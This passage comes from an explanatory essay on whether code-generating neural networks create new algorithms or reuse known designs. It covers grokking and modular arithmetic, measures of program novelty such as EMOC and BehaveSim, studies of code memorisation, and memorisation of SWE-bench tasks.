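The shortest distance to u in at most k steps is the smallest sum, over all neighbours v, of the distance to v and the length of the road from v to u. Xu and colleagues used graph neural networks, which repeatedly combine information from neighbouring points. If the network combines this information by taking a minimum, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is a straight-line rule. With summing, which was more common, the trained part also has to approximate the minimum.

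Both kinds of network did well inside the training range, but the network with the minimum did much better on graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths. Errors on the shortest-path task rose when the training graphs had very few or very many connections. Xu and colleagues conclude that a network can extrapolate if its structure or its input supplies the nonlinear steps, so that training only has to find the rest. Supplying those steps takes knowledge of the problem or an extensive search over designs.

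Courtois and colleagues showed how fragile such success can be. Their task was to fill in a shape given its outline. A simple rule works for most shapes: move along a row of pixels, count the outline pixels passed so far, and fill whenever the count is odd. After training on 10,000 shapes, a large image-processing network produced fills that had a 99.8% overlap with the correct ones on new shapes of the same kind, but only 51% on one far more intricate shape.

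They then built a network whose structure matched the counting rule for a single row. After training on rows with ten outline pixels, it handled rows with twenty at an error of 10⁻⁷, but it learned the rule only when they made it at least four times as wide as the rule requires. When they enlarged one of its filters, it failed to learn the task at all. With extra layers, it learned an approximation whose error rose from about 10⁻⁴ on rows with four outline pixels to 10⁻² on rows with twenty. They take the failures as support for Domingos, but the success refutes the general claim that gradient descent can only produce a model that copies nearby training examples.

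### A network that learned a procedure

In the shape-filling case, the researchers had designed the network around the rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a network had learned a rule nobody had built into it. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

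Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network calculates. It places each number on a circle and adds the angles. The method is easiest to follow on a clock face, where numbers run modulo 12 and each hour is 30°. To add 9 and 5, start with their angles, 270° and 150°. The network never adds these directly. It holds their sines and cosines, and combines them with the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

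$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 270° and 150° these give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°, or two o'clock. The network then scores every candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and this result. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore runs several clocks at different speeds and adds the scores. With a second clock that moves 150° per hour, the totals separate:

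| Candidate answer | 30° clock | 150° clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network for 113 used five speeds. Removing any one of them from its output clearly hurt its performance, while removing everything else improved it. These results show that the network depends on the trigonometric method, so they are much stronger evidence than a resemblance between its weights and a formula.

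The change was also more gradual than the test accuracy suggests. The network memorised its training pairs during the first 1,400 passes, then built the trigonometric method over the next 8,000 while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy jumped only as the memorised answers faded. Weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, drove the change because the general method needs smaller weights than a stored table. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, test accuracy never jumped.

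The network had seen every number during training, so the unseen pairs lay inside Marcus's training space. The result shows that a network can answer inside that space without copying the answer from a nearby training example, even though the training pairs contained only sums and no method for finding them. It doesn't show that networks can go beyond that space.

Domingos's theorem is compatible with this, as work on the same task shows. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that a network whose similarity measure stays fixed needs a constant fraction of all possible pairs to learn modular addition, and that networks whose measure can change can generalise far better. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) used kernel machines and repeatedly re-learned the features they compare, which raised their accuracy on unseen cases from near zero to perfect. A weighted sum of similarities can therefore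 carry out a general rule once the similarity reflects the structure of the problem.

Later researchers found related methods in other networks. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models, trained on general text, add numbers in a similar way. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers. Different settings can produce networks that look quite different inside, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they share one underlying method.

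Multiplication modulo 113 seemed to be an exception, because earlier studies had found no such tidy structure. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found it by listing the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, they can be multiplied by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Nguyen's network had turned multiplication into addition in this way and then used the clock method. About 80% of training runs from different random starts showed the same pattern. Nguyen relied on the structure of the weights and activity, and did not run the removal tests that Nanda and colleagues did.

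The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* generalises from such cases, proposing that deep learning succeeds because training searches for simple algorithms made of reusable parts. It acknowledges that the evidence shows only that networks can learn such solutions, not that they always do. The clearest cases also involve tasks with a short, exact rule, which are easier to analyse than a request for a program.

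### Longer inputs than in training

Input length is a convenient test of the premise because it is easy to measure. If a transformer trains on inputs of up to 50 symbols, an input of 100 symbols is equally far outside the training range on any task. If distance alone determined success, performance should fall similarly on all tasks of similar difficulty.

In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, which holds that a transformer tends to extrapolate to inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations correspond to steps a transformer can easily learn.

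Later theory mostly uses a more precise relative called C-RASP, whose programs count the positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can check whether a text has more opening than closing brackets, because that takes only two counts and a comparison. No C-RASP program can solve the parity problem, which is to decide whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested transformers on a range of patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The transformers remained reliable far beyond the training length on patterns that C-RASP can express, but their accuracy collapsed soon after that length on the others.

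Parity is also the rule behind the shape-filling task. A transformer struggles to extend it, but Courtois and colleagues' purpose-built network extended it almost perfectly. Both results fit Xu and colleagues' view that extrapolation depends on how well the network's structure matches the algorithm.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantee for C-RASP assumes an idealised learner, which trains on ever longer inputs and eventually settles on one algorithm. The guarantee doesn't specify how long those inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general formula can give the required length, because it can grow faster than any computable function. For transformers that calculate with fixed precision, as real ones do, the paper proves an exponential upper bound on that length.

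That length is still far too long for a useful guarantee, although transformers often need much shorter inputs in practice. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a polynomial limit by measuring the inputs in compressed form. It also calls C-RASP the most predictive framework available, but notes that the theory predicts success on restricted versions of parity no matter how loose the restriction is.

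For code generators, these results concern the length of the code a model reads and writes. As with sorting, a model that can't compute parity itself can still write a program that does, such as `sum(bits) % 2`.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Laura Ruis and colleagues studied what large language models draw on when they answer ordinary questions, which none of the work above shows. Their paper, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), examined two models with 7 and 35 billion weights. They used influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. Like the path kernel, this method compares gradients, but it takes them from the finished model instead of the whole course of training. They applied it to a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the models' training text.

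For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents differed from question to question. The answers to simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line, usually didn't appear in the influential documents, and a document that influenced one problem tended to influence others of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated a procedure, either with a formula or in code.

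The study therefore suggests that the same model can retrieve facts and apply general methods. Its estimates are approximate, and it sampled only a small part of the training text, so some answers may have been in documents outside the sample. The result also gives only limited support to the idea that models can produce new program designs, because these models applied methods that their training text already explained, whereas Nanda's network had to learn its method from sums alone.

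### When the premise holds

Every network trained by gradient descent builds its answers from the contributions of its training examples, but it answers by staying close to those examples only under certain conditions. It is likely to do so when memorising fits the data as well as a rule would and nothing in training favours the rule, as in Nanda's network without weight decay. It is also likely to do so when its structure makes the rule hard to learn, as with parity in transformers. A network may fail even on a simple rule where the training data leave some of its weights unadjusted.

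The premise that training makes a network interpolate fails when the network's structure suits the rule to be learned and training favours that rule over memorising examples. Nobody can yet say in advance which of these conditions hold for a code generator given a real request. The theorem therefore can't show that a generator must reproduce known designs, and critics who claim this need evidence from the programs it writes.

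Nanda's network could add using trigonometry but couldn't write the method down, so the researchers had to reconstruct it from the weights. A code generator needs more than the ability to carry out a new algorithm, because it has to express the algorithm as text.

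## What counts as a new program, and how newness is measured

Almost every program a code generator writes is new in some respect, if only because nobody has typed exactly the same characters before. The second premise of the interpolation argument is about new program designs, so testing it requires a way to tell a new design from a rewording.

### Five levels of newness

Quicksort is a standard way to sort a list. It picks one item, called the pivot. It moves smaller items in front of the pivot and larger items behind it, then sorts each part the same way. A programmer can change a quicksort program at five levels.

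| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | The variable `pivot` becomes `p` |
| Syntax tree | A loop becomes a one-line list expression |
| Behaviour | The list comes out in descending order |
| Algorithm | Merge sort, which sorts two halves separately and then merges them, replaces quicksort |
| Architecture | The sorting moves into a separate service that several programs share |

A program can change at one level without changing at the others. Reversing the order of a sorting program's output doesn't change its method, and switching it to merge sort rewrites the program without changing its output. Researchers therefore distinguish structural novelty (newness in how a program is built) from behavioural novelty (newness in what it computes). Voigt and colleagues, for example, use one distance for syntax trees and another for behaviour. The second premise concerns algorithms and architecture.

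A new syntax tree is weak evidence that a program does something new or works in a new way. In *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, Sohail and Ali (2025) take a function that checks whether a² + b² = c² and add a line that calculates the factorials of a and b but never uses them. The new version has a different tree and needs more time and memory, but it reaches the same answer in the same way.

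Algorithms are the hardest level to define. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky treats an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same. Many programs implement quicksort, while quicksort and merge sort are different algorithms that compute the same function. He concedes that deciding which programs belong together is "a subjective decision".

In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders, so 48 and 18 give remainders of 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is 6. Euclid himself described repeated subtraction, which takes more steps but suits a child who hasn't learned to divide. Most mathematicians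 call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

Small changes can also add up to a new algorithm. A common variant of quicksort uses the median of three items as its pivot. Using five items instead of three hardly makes a new algorithm, nor does using seven instead of five. But if the number grows to cover the whole list, finding the first pivot is practically as hard as sorting, and few people would still call the result quicksort. Blass and his co-authors add that whether an algorithm counts as new depends on the purpose. A difference in memory use may matter to someone programming a phone but not a large computer.

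Some cases are clear: quicksort and merge sort are different algorithms. But a critic who says that generators never produce new algorithms has to state how different an algorithm must be from existing ones to count as new.

### Three hard cases

A quicksort with renamed variables is new in wording only, and for nearly every purpose it is the same design.

It is less clear whether joining two familiar modules for the first time produces a new design. Suppose a generator connects a program that forecasts traffic to one that plans delivery routes. The text, the syntax tree and the overall behaviour are new, but both algorithms are old. If the forecast simply feeds into the planner, the architecture is also common. If the planner has to request new forecasts while it searches, the way the two interact may be new. A critic who counts no such combination as a new design must say the same of much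 human software. Counting every combination, however, would make the second premise too easy to refute.

In the last case, a system rediscovers an old algorithm it never saw. The second premise is about what a system can produce from the programs it knows, so such a rediscovery would count against that premise, even though it would add nothing to computer science. But it is hard to prove that the system never saw the algorithm. An algorithm that nobody had thought of before avoids this problem, because it can't have been in the training data.

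### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity by how an idea arises, and *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes her definitions. Combinational creativity produces unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. Exploratory creativity searches an existing space of possibilities and finds ideas nobody had found before. Transformational creativity changes the space by altering or dropping one of its defining rules.

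*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses coding tests that correspond to these three kinds: harder versions of a known task, new combinations of skills learned separately, and tasks that need a different kind of solution. Only the last requires a generator to leave the existing space of designs, but combination can still produce a distinct algorithm. For example, Blass sorts exam papers by putting small stacks in order with insertion sort, which places one paper at a time, and then merging the stacks. The resulting procedure differs from both of the standard methods it uses.

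*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests the first two kinds. For combination, a language model merged code from different fields into one working program, then wrote a problem that the program solves. For exploration, one model solved a problem and another banned something the solution relied on, such as an operator or a pattern of loops. The first model then tried again, and the bans accumulated until it failed. Increasing model size improved combination much more than exploration. Larger models also solved more problems but departed less from the baseline solutions.

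Sun and colleagues test "exploration" by making a familiar task harder, while Wang and colleagues test it by forbidding the familiar solution. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, so the two studies' exploration results are not interchangeable.

Whether a program counts as new depends as much on what it is compared with as on how newness is labelled. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), a language model grades each attempt by an agent at a machine-learning task as routine, combinational, exploratory, transformational or a mixture. The grader reduces the attempt to a list of choices, such as the type of model and the training objective, and ignores comments and code cleanup. It then compares the list with the agent's own earlier attempts, so a textbook method can count as new if the agent hasn't used it before.

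### Text, trees, outputs and embeddings

Automatic measures score how similar two programs are. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, tested common measures on pairs of programs whose relationship they knew. In the table, 1 means identical. The first pair is two versions of bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. One version uses loops and the other calls itself. The second pair is two route-planning programs, one of which always moves to the nearest unvisited point and the other to the farthest. The last column averages the scores for 18 pairs of different algorithms, mostly sorting methods, that give the same results.

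| Measure | Same method, different code | Opposite rule, similar code | Different methods, same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap (BLEU) | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Syntax trees | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Learned embedding | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Outputs | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A measure of algorithmic similarity should be high in the first column and low in the other two. Text overlap and tree comparison are low in the first column and high in the second, where the route programs differ only in whether they call `argmin` or `argmax`. Embedding similarity is high in all three columns. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing outputs gives the right result in the first two columns but treats all correct sorting programs as the same.

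Some novelty scores combine these measures and inherit their faults. Wang and colleagues compare programs u and v with

$$\text{novelty} = \bigl(1 - \cos(e_u, e_v)\bigr) + \left(1 - \frac{|G_u \cap G_v|}{|G_u \cup G_v|}\right)$$

where e is a program's embedding, cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and G is the set of all four-character strings in the program. Renaming `pivot` to `p` removes strings such as `pivo`, so it raises the second part of the score without changing the design. Wang and colleagues multiply novelty by correctness, which keeps broken programs from scoring well. Their rankings agreed fairly closely with those of human experts, with a correlation of 0.78, but that doesn't show that a high score means a new algorithm.

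### EMOC

Sohail and Ali tried to capture a program's algorithm more directly by running the program and recording how its resource use grows. Their measure, EMOC, has four parts: evaluation, memory, operations and complexity. Here is how it would compare bubble sort with merge sort.

1. **Evaluation.** Run both programs on the same lists. The value is 0 if the outputs agree and 1 if they ever differ. Both programs sort correctly, so it is 0.
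2. **Memory.** Run each program on longer and longer lists, and divide each memory reading by the previous one. If the lists double in length, the extra memory that merge sort needs doubles too, giving ratios of about 2. Bubble sort works within the original list, so its ratios stay near 1.
3. **Operations.** Count the basic operations in each program, such as additions and multiplications.
4. **Complexity.** Calculate the same kind of ratios for running time. A simple bubble sort makes 4,950 comparisons for 100 items and 19,900 for 200, a ratio of about 4. Merge sort needs roughly 660 and 1,530, a ratio of about 2.3.

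Together these numbers give each program a position in a space. Programs that lie far apart probably use different algorithms, but programs that lie close together may as well. For example, insertion sort and bubble sort both take about four times as long when a randomly ordered list doubles in length, and neither needs an extra list, so only the operation counts can separate them. Those counts also depend on how each program is written.

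The researchers collected 350 Python programs for sorting, searching and testing for prime numbers. When they grouped the sorting programs automatically by EMOC position, the groups matched the known algorithms with 79.1% accuracy. That is accurate enough to estimate the variety in a large collection, but not to establish that a particular program is a new algorithm.

They then had gpt-4o, an OpenAI model, write sorting programs at temperatures from 0.75 to 1.1. Every program that ran sorted correctly. Higher temperatures produced more kinds of operation, but the researchers concluded that this did not lead to a high variety of algorithm types.

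In another test, they added "Focus on generating a novel or unique algorithm" to the request. They present the results as a chart of EMOC scores and don't identify any new sorting method. A wide spread of scores would show only that the programs differed from one another. To count as new, a program would also have to differ from every known sorting method.

### BehaveSim

Zhang and Lu proposed comparing programs by the steps they take to reach an answer. Their measure, BehaveSim, records each program's intermediate solutions, which for sorting are the states of the list as it changes. For example, bubble sort turns the list 2 3 1 into 2 1 3 and then 1 2 3, while selection sort, which repeatedly swaps the smallest remaining item into the next position, turns it into 1 3 2 and then 1 2 3.

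| | Bubble sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 3 1 | 2 3 1 |
| After one swap | 2 1 3 | 1 3 2 |
| After two swaps | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |

BehaveSim first measures the distance between individual states. For lists, it counts the edits needed to turn one into the other and divides by the largest possible number. Any two different orders of three items are two edits apart, so here the distance is 0 for identical states and 1 for all others.

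Next it matches the two sequences by dynamic time warping. This method pairs up the states in order, allows one state to match several if one program takes more steps, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Here the first and last states match exactly and the middle ones don't, so the total is 1. The similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\text{total distance}}{\text{length of the shorter sequence}} = 1 - \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.67$$

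A bubble sort that uses recursion instead of loops passes through the same states as the ordinary version, so the total distance is 0 and the similarity is 1. BehaveSim averages such scores over many inputs because the score from a single input can be misleading. For example, an insertion sort that moves items by swapping neighbours goes through the same states as bubble sort on 2 3 1, but on 4 3 2 1 their states first differ after the third swap.

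The similarity score also depends on which states one records. If one waits until the 1 has reached its place before recording insertion sort's next state, its sequence shrinks to 2 3 1 and 1 2 3, and its similarity to bubble sort on this list falls from 1 to 0.5. In Zhang and Lu's tests, recording fewer states raised the average similarity between different algorithms from 0.46 to as much as 0.74.

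With full recordings, BehaveSim did better than the older measures. It gave 1.00 to all six pairs that used the same method in different code, and between 0.29 and 0.79 to pairs of different sorting algorithms. But no cutoff separates new algorithms from variants. Two programs that explore a tree level by level, one starting on the left and one on the right, scored 0.69. Two programs that multiply matrices with their loops in a different order scored 0.32. Most programmers would say the programs in each pair use the same algorithm, yet both pairs scored lower than some pairs of different sorting algorithms.

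BehaveSim is useful for finding programs that are new only in their code. Zhang and Lu examined route-planning programs from an automated search and found two that looked different but both went to the nearest unvisited point. One contained an elaborate formula for future options, but a bug set that part to zero. In the other, distance outweighed everything else. Zhang and Lu also used BehaveSim to keep the candidates in such a search varied. With one search method, the best programs' routes went from 25% longer than the best known routes to 17% longer.

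BehaveSim works only for algorithms that build up or improve a solution in steps. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) covers a wider range of problems by having a language model label each program's general approach, specific techniques and data structures. Two programs differ strongly if their general approaches differ, moderately if only their techniques do, and weakly if only their data structures do.

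They also used six language models to judge the similarity of 100 pairs of programs. The models' judgments differed mainly on when a variation becomes a distinct algorithm, the same problem that Blass and his co-authors described. The final collection contains 7,623 pairs chosen as algorithmically different, but in 675 of them the two programs have identical labels.

Jangra and Muresan measured variety with a score that ranges from 1, if all the programs in a set are the same, to the number of programs, if they have nothing in common. Human solutions averaged 14.3, while 50 ordinary samples from the most varied of 24 models averaged 4.8. Higher temperatures increased variety a little, with diminishing returns. Asking one model repeatedly for a solution unlike its earlier ones worked much better and reached 70.5% of the human score on sets of equal size. So a model's ordinary samples understate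 the range of algorithms it can write, although all of those algorithms may be well known.

These measures were designed for short programs that solve one well-defined problem. Researchers still depend on experts to read the code and judge whether a large program's architecture is new, as Lattner did with the AI-written compiler.

### Whether a design was absent from training

Even a perfect measure of similarity needs something to compare a program with. For the second premise, that is everything the generator saw in training. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the closest document d in the training collection C:

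$$\text{novelty}(y) = \min_{d \in C} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr)$$

Here φ turns a text into an embedding. A paraphrase shares few long strings of words with its source, so a search for copied text would classify it as new, but its embedding stays close to the source's. The researchers retrieve the 100 passages most similar to each output and compare them with it piece by piece. They then divide the similarity by the typical similarity for human writing outside the training data. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as that human writing typically is.

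When the method was applied to prose and mathematics, correct answers to mathematical problems were closer to the training data than correct answers to general questions, because there are few ways to write a valid solution. Code might show the same effect, so a close match wouldn't prove copying. A close match could also differ in an important way, such as using `argmax` instead of `argmin`. A program that is far from anything in the training data might still use a known algorithm.

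The method also requires the whole training collection. Davydov and colleagues used SmolLM, a family of small models with public training data, and their index took up about 20 terabytes. Companies keep their training sets secret, so researchers cannot build such an index for most leading generators. Searching the public web is a poor substitute, because a developer may have trained on private code, deleted pages or programs written by other models. The training data may also contain an algorithm as a description in a research paper or as code in another programming language.

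Some researchers therefore invent tasks. Sun and colleagues turned a 2010 puzzle game about robot factories into a custom programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. The solutions are very unlikely to be in a model's training data, but the ideas behind them could be. Sun and colleagues compare the game's logic to finite-state automata, a standard topic in computer science, though they argue that its puzzles need unusual strategies.

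Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried to test rediscovery by making models forget known algorithms. Retraining a model without a famous algorithm would cost too much, so they used unlearning, extra training that rewards a model for answering questions without revealing the algorithm. They applied it to 20 algorithms in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights, then set problems that required the missing algorithm. The models could run code and received feedback on failed attempts. Nine of the algorithms, including Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices, were not recovered by any model without hints.

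The successes are hard to interpret because unlearning didn't remove all of the models' knowledge. After the Gemma-4-12B model unlearned Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, its answers to about a quarter of the test questions still revealed the method, and it "reinvented" the method in 88% of its attempts.

The failures are ambiguous too. With step-by-step hints, Gemma still wrote Strassen's method in 88% of attempts, so it had not lost the necessary coding skill. It may have failed because it could not find the idea, or because unlearning had trained it not to reveal the idea and so steered it away from a solution it could otherwise have found.

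## How far generated code copies existing code and designs

Copying by a code generator can mean three things. Verbatim recall is reproducing a stretch of training code word for word. Near-copying keeps the particular content of an existing program but changes its names, order or layout. Reuse of a known design means writing new code for someone else's algorithm or architecture, as a programmer does when writing quicksort from memory. The interpolation argument is about designs, but most measurements are of text, which is easier to compare automatically.

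Generated code can also closely match existing code without copying it when there are few sensible ways to write something, so a study needs to estimate what an independent author would have written.

### Counts of copied text in 2021 and 2022

GitHub (2021) counted how often Copilot repeated its training code verbatim. During Copilot's development, nearly 300 employees used it in their daily work, and GitHub collected 453,780 of its suggestions for Python code. GitHub then searched for suggestions that shared a sequence of at least 60 words with the training code, counting brackets and punctuation marks as words. An average line had about ten words, so the threshold was roughly six lines. Code that the user had already typed counted towards the length.

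The filter found 473 suggestions, and GitHub discarded near repeats, leaving 185. Of these, 144 were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or routine approaches that leave a programmer little choice. The other 41 were recitations. That is about one suggestion in 11,000, or one for every ten weeks that a person used the tool for Python.

All 41 recitations matched code in at least ten different files, and 35 of them matched code in more than a hundred. One text, the GNU General Public License, appeared more than 700,000 times in Copilot's training data. Copilot recited mostly near the beginning of a file, before the user had written much that was specific to the project. The count leaves out near-copies, because changing a few variable names can break up a long match.

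*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) added a comparison with people. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system, solved programming contest problems by generating a very large number of programs and filtering them. Its developers took solutions to 16 problems and measured the longest string of characters that each one shared with the training data, then did the same with human solutions.

AlphaCode's solutions and human solutions had similar overlap with the contest solutions in the training data. AlphaCode's longest matches were slightly longer on average, but very long matches were more common among human solutions. About 3% of human solutions and less than 1% of AlphaCode's had a match of more than 600 characters, which is roughly the length of the median contest solution in the training data (606 characters). Contestants evidently copy code too, since one ready-made 805-character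 class for reading input quickly appears in 1.66% of all human Python solutions.

Most of the text that AlphaCode shared with its training data also dealt with reading input. The developers split 50 of its solutions into pieces by repeatedly removing the longest match with the training data, and found no sign that it had copied the core logic. In one example, the longest piece was 183 characters of code that read in a network of points and recorded which ones were connected. After that, AlphaCode's solution and the training program did different things.

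*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) describes AlphaCode's programs as a mixture of many people's code. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average similarity to the closest human program was 0.56 in C++ and 0.50 in Python, yet only 3.3% of the C++ fragments and 8.9% of the Python fragments were absent from human programs. These figures fit the idea that generators combine existing pieces of code, but they don't show whether the resulting algorithms were new.

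### What makes a model memorise code

Anyone with a model's training data can directly test what the model has memorized by giving it the beginning of a training sample and checking whether it continues with exactly the same tokens. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, ran this test on StarCoder2, a family of models with public training data. They asked for the next 50 tokens of each of 1,000 Java samples.

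Longer prompts and larger models both increased recall. The largest model, with 15 billion weights, continued 45.5% of the samples exactly when given 100 tokens of context and 54.9% when given 250. The smallest, with 3 billion weights, continued 38.9% and 48.3% exactly. These rates are high partly because every sample had more than three copies in the training data.

To isolate the effect of duplication, Salerno and colleagues trained the models further on 20,000 new Java files, going through them three times. They then compared passages that occurred once in those files with passages that occurred more often.

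| Copies of the passage | Recall, 3 billion weights | Recall, 15 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 63.1% | 60.9% |

Some of this recall did not come from the extra training, since the smaller model could already continue 26% of the most duplicated passages beforehand, perhaps because Java code is so repetitive. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that duplication has a similar effect in language models generally. In one comparison, models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained without them. The survey leaves open whether duplication affects code and prose differently.

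Recall also depends on the type of content. Two of the researchers sorted the original samples by type and found that the 15-billion-weight model had recalled 81% of the data tables and 76% of the licence notices, but only 35% of the program logic. Licence notices are copied from project to project without changes, and nobody can work out the entries in a data table from first principles. Program logic can be written in more ways, and a model can often reconstruct it without remembering the exact words.

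### The same logic in different words

Near-copying is harder to detect, because a model that writes a function equivalent to one in its training data may be using general programming ability rather than recalling that function. To distinguish the two, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used a second model as a control in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. For most of their tests, the control was an earlier version of the same model, saved before it was trained on the data in question.

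They gave both models the name and inputs of a training function, along with the code that came before it. A coding agent then ran the original function and the two generated versions on about ten test inputs and compared everything they did, including the files they wrote and the errors they raised. The researchers counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

1. The model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
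2. Its text overlapped little with the original, with a BLEU score below 0.75.
3. The control's version did not reach the 80% mark.

In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model wrote a completely reorganised function that gave the same output as the original on 80% of the inputs, while the control's version never gave the same output. An independent author could hardly have guessed those values, so this is good evidence that the model had memorised them.

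Across four models and five programming languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% for nearly verbatim copies. For the largest model, a search for similar text would have missed 92% of the functions that behaved like the originals. The control isn't perfect, because the later training may also have made the model a better programmer, which may explain some of the matches.

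These rates are far below the 54.9% for StarCoder2, but the two studies measured different things. Salerno and colleagues asked for 50 tokens of heavily duplicated text, while Meeus and colleagues asked for whole functions of 10 to 50 lines and kept only those with logic that an owner might want to protect. Both forms of memorisation are uncommon for a typical function of that kind.

Python functions that the model copied nearly verbatim had an average of 4.8 textual near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce. Functions that it reproduced in different words had few textual duplicates but an average of 83 others with similar meaning, compared with 14. Models therefore seem to learn the wording of code that recurs nearly verbatim and the logic of code that recurs in many versions. Well-known algorithms and architectures recur in many versions,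 so if the same pattern holds for them, a generator should reuse popular designs while writing mostly new text.

### Recall of benchmark repositories

Memorization can also inflate the test scores that developers cite as evidence of programming skill. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a real bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The projects and the fixes are public.

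In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the project's name and the bug report, and asked which file contained the bug. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file in 76% of the tasks. On tasks from seven other popular Python projects, the best models scored about 55%. Leaving out reports that mentioned a file path lowered the scores but didn't remove the gap.

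Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised both individual tasks and the habits of the 12 projects. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because o3 scored 59% on newer tasks from the same 12 projects, so most of the drop occurred without a change of project. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, since human reviewers had selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions.

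In a second test, the researchers deleted the functions that the real repair had changed and asked models to write them again. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in its answers matched the real code, compared with 18.2% for newer tasks from the same projects. In a third test, they gave models the code just before each changed passage, and the models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks, depending on the model. That test had no comparison group, and a short passage might be easy to guess.

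OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports clearer cases of copying. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or repairs from memory. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the bug report and the exact change to a pattern for checking usernames. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

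Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much memory helps an agent that can read the code for itself, which the tests above don't measure. They disguised the projects without changing what the code did. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, classes and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug.

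The disguise lowered the success rates of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. For the three models tested in more detail, renaming alone lowered the success rate by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewriting the code near the bug lowered it by at most 2.8. Agents in disguised projects spent most of their additional steps looking for the code to change. In one task, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to make the same repair.

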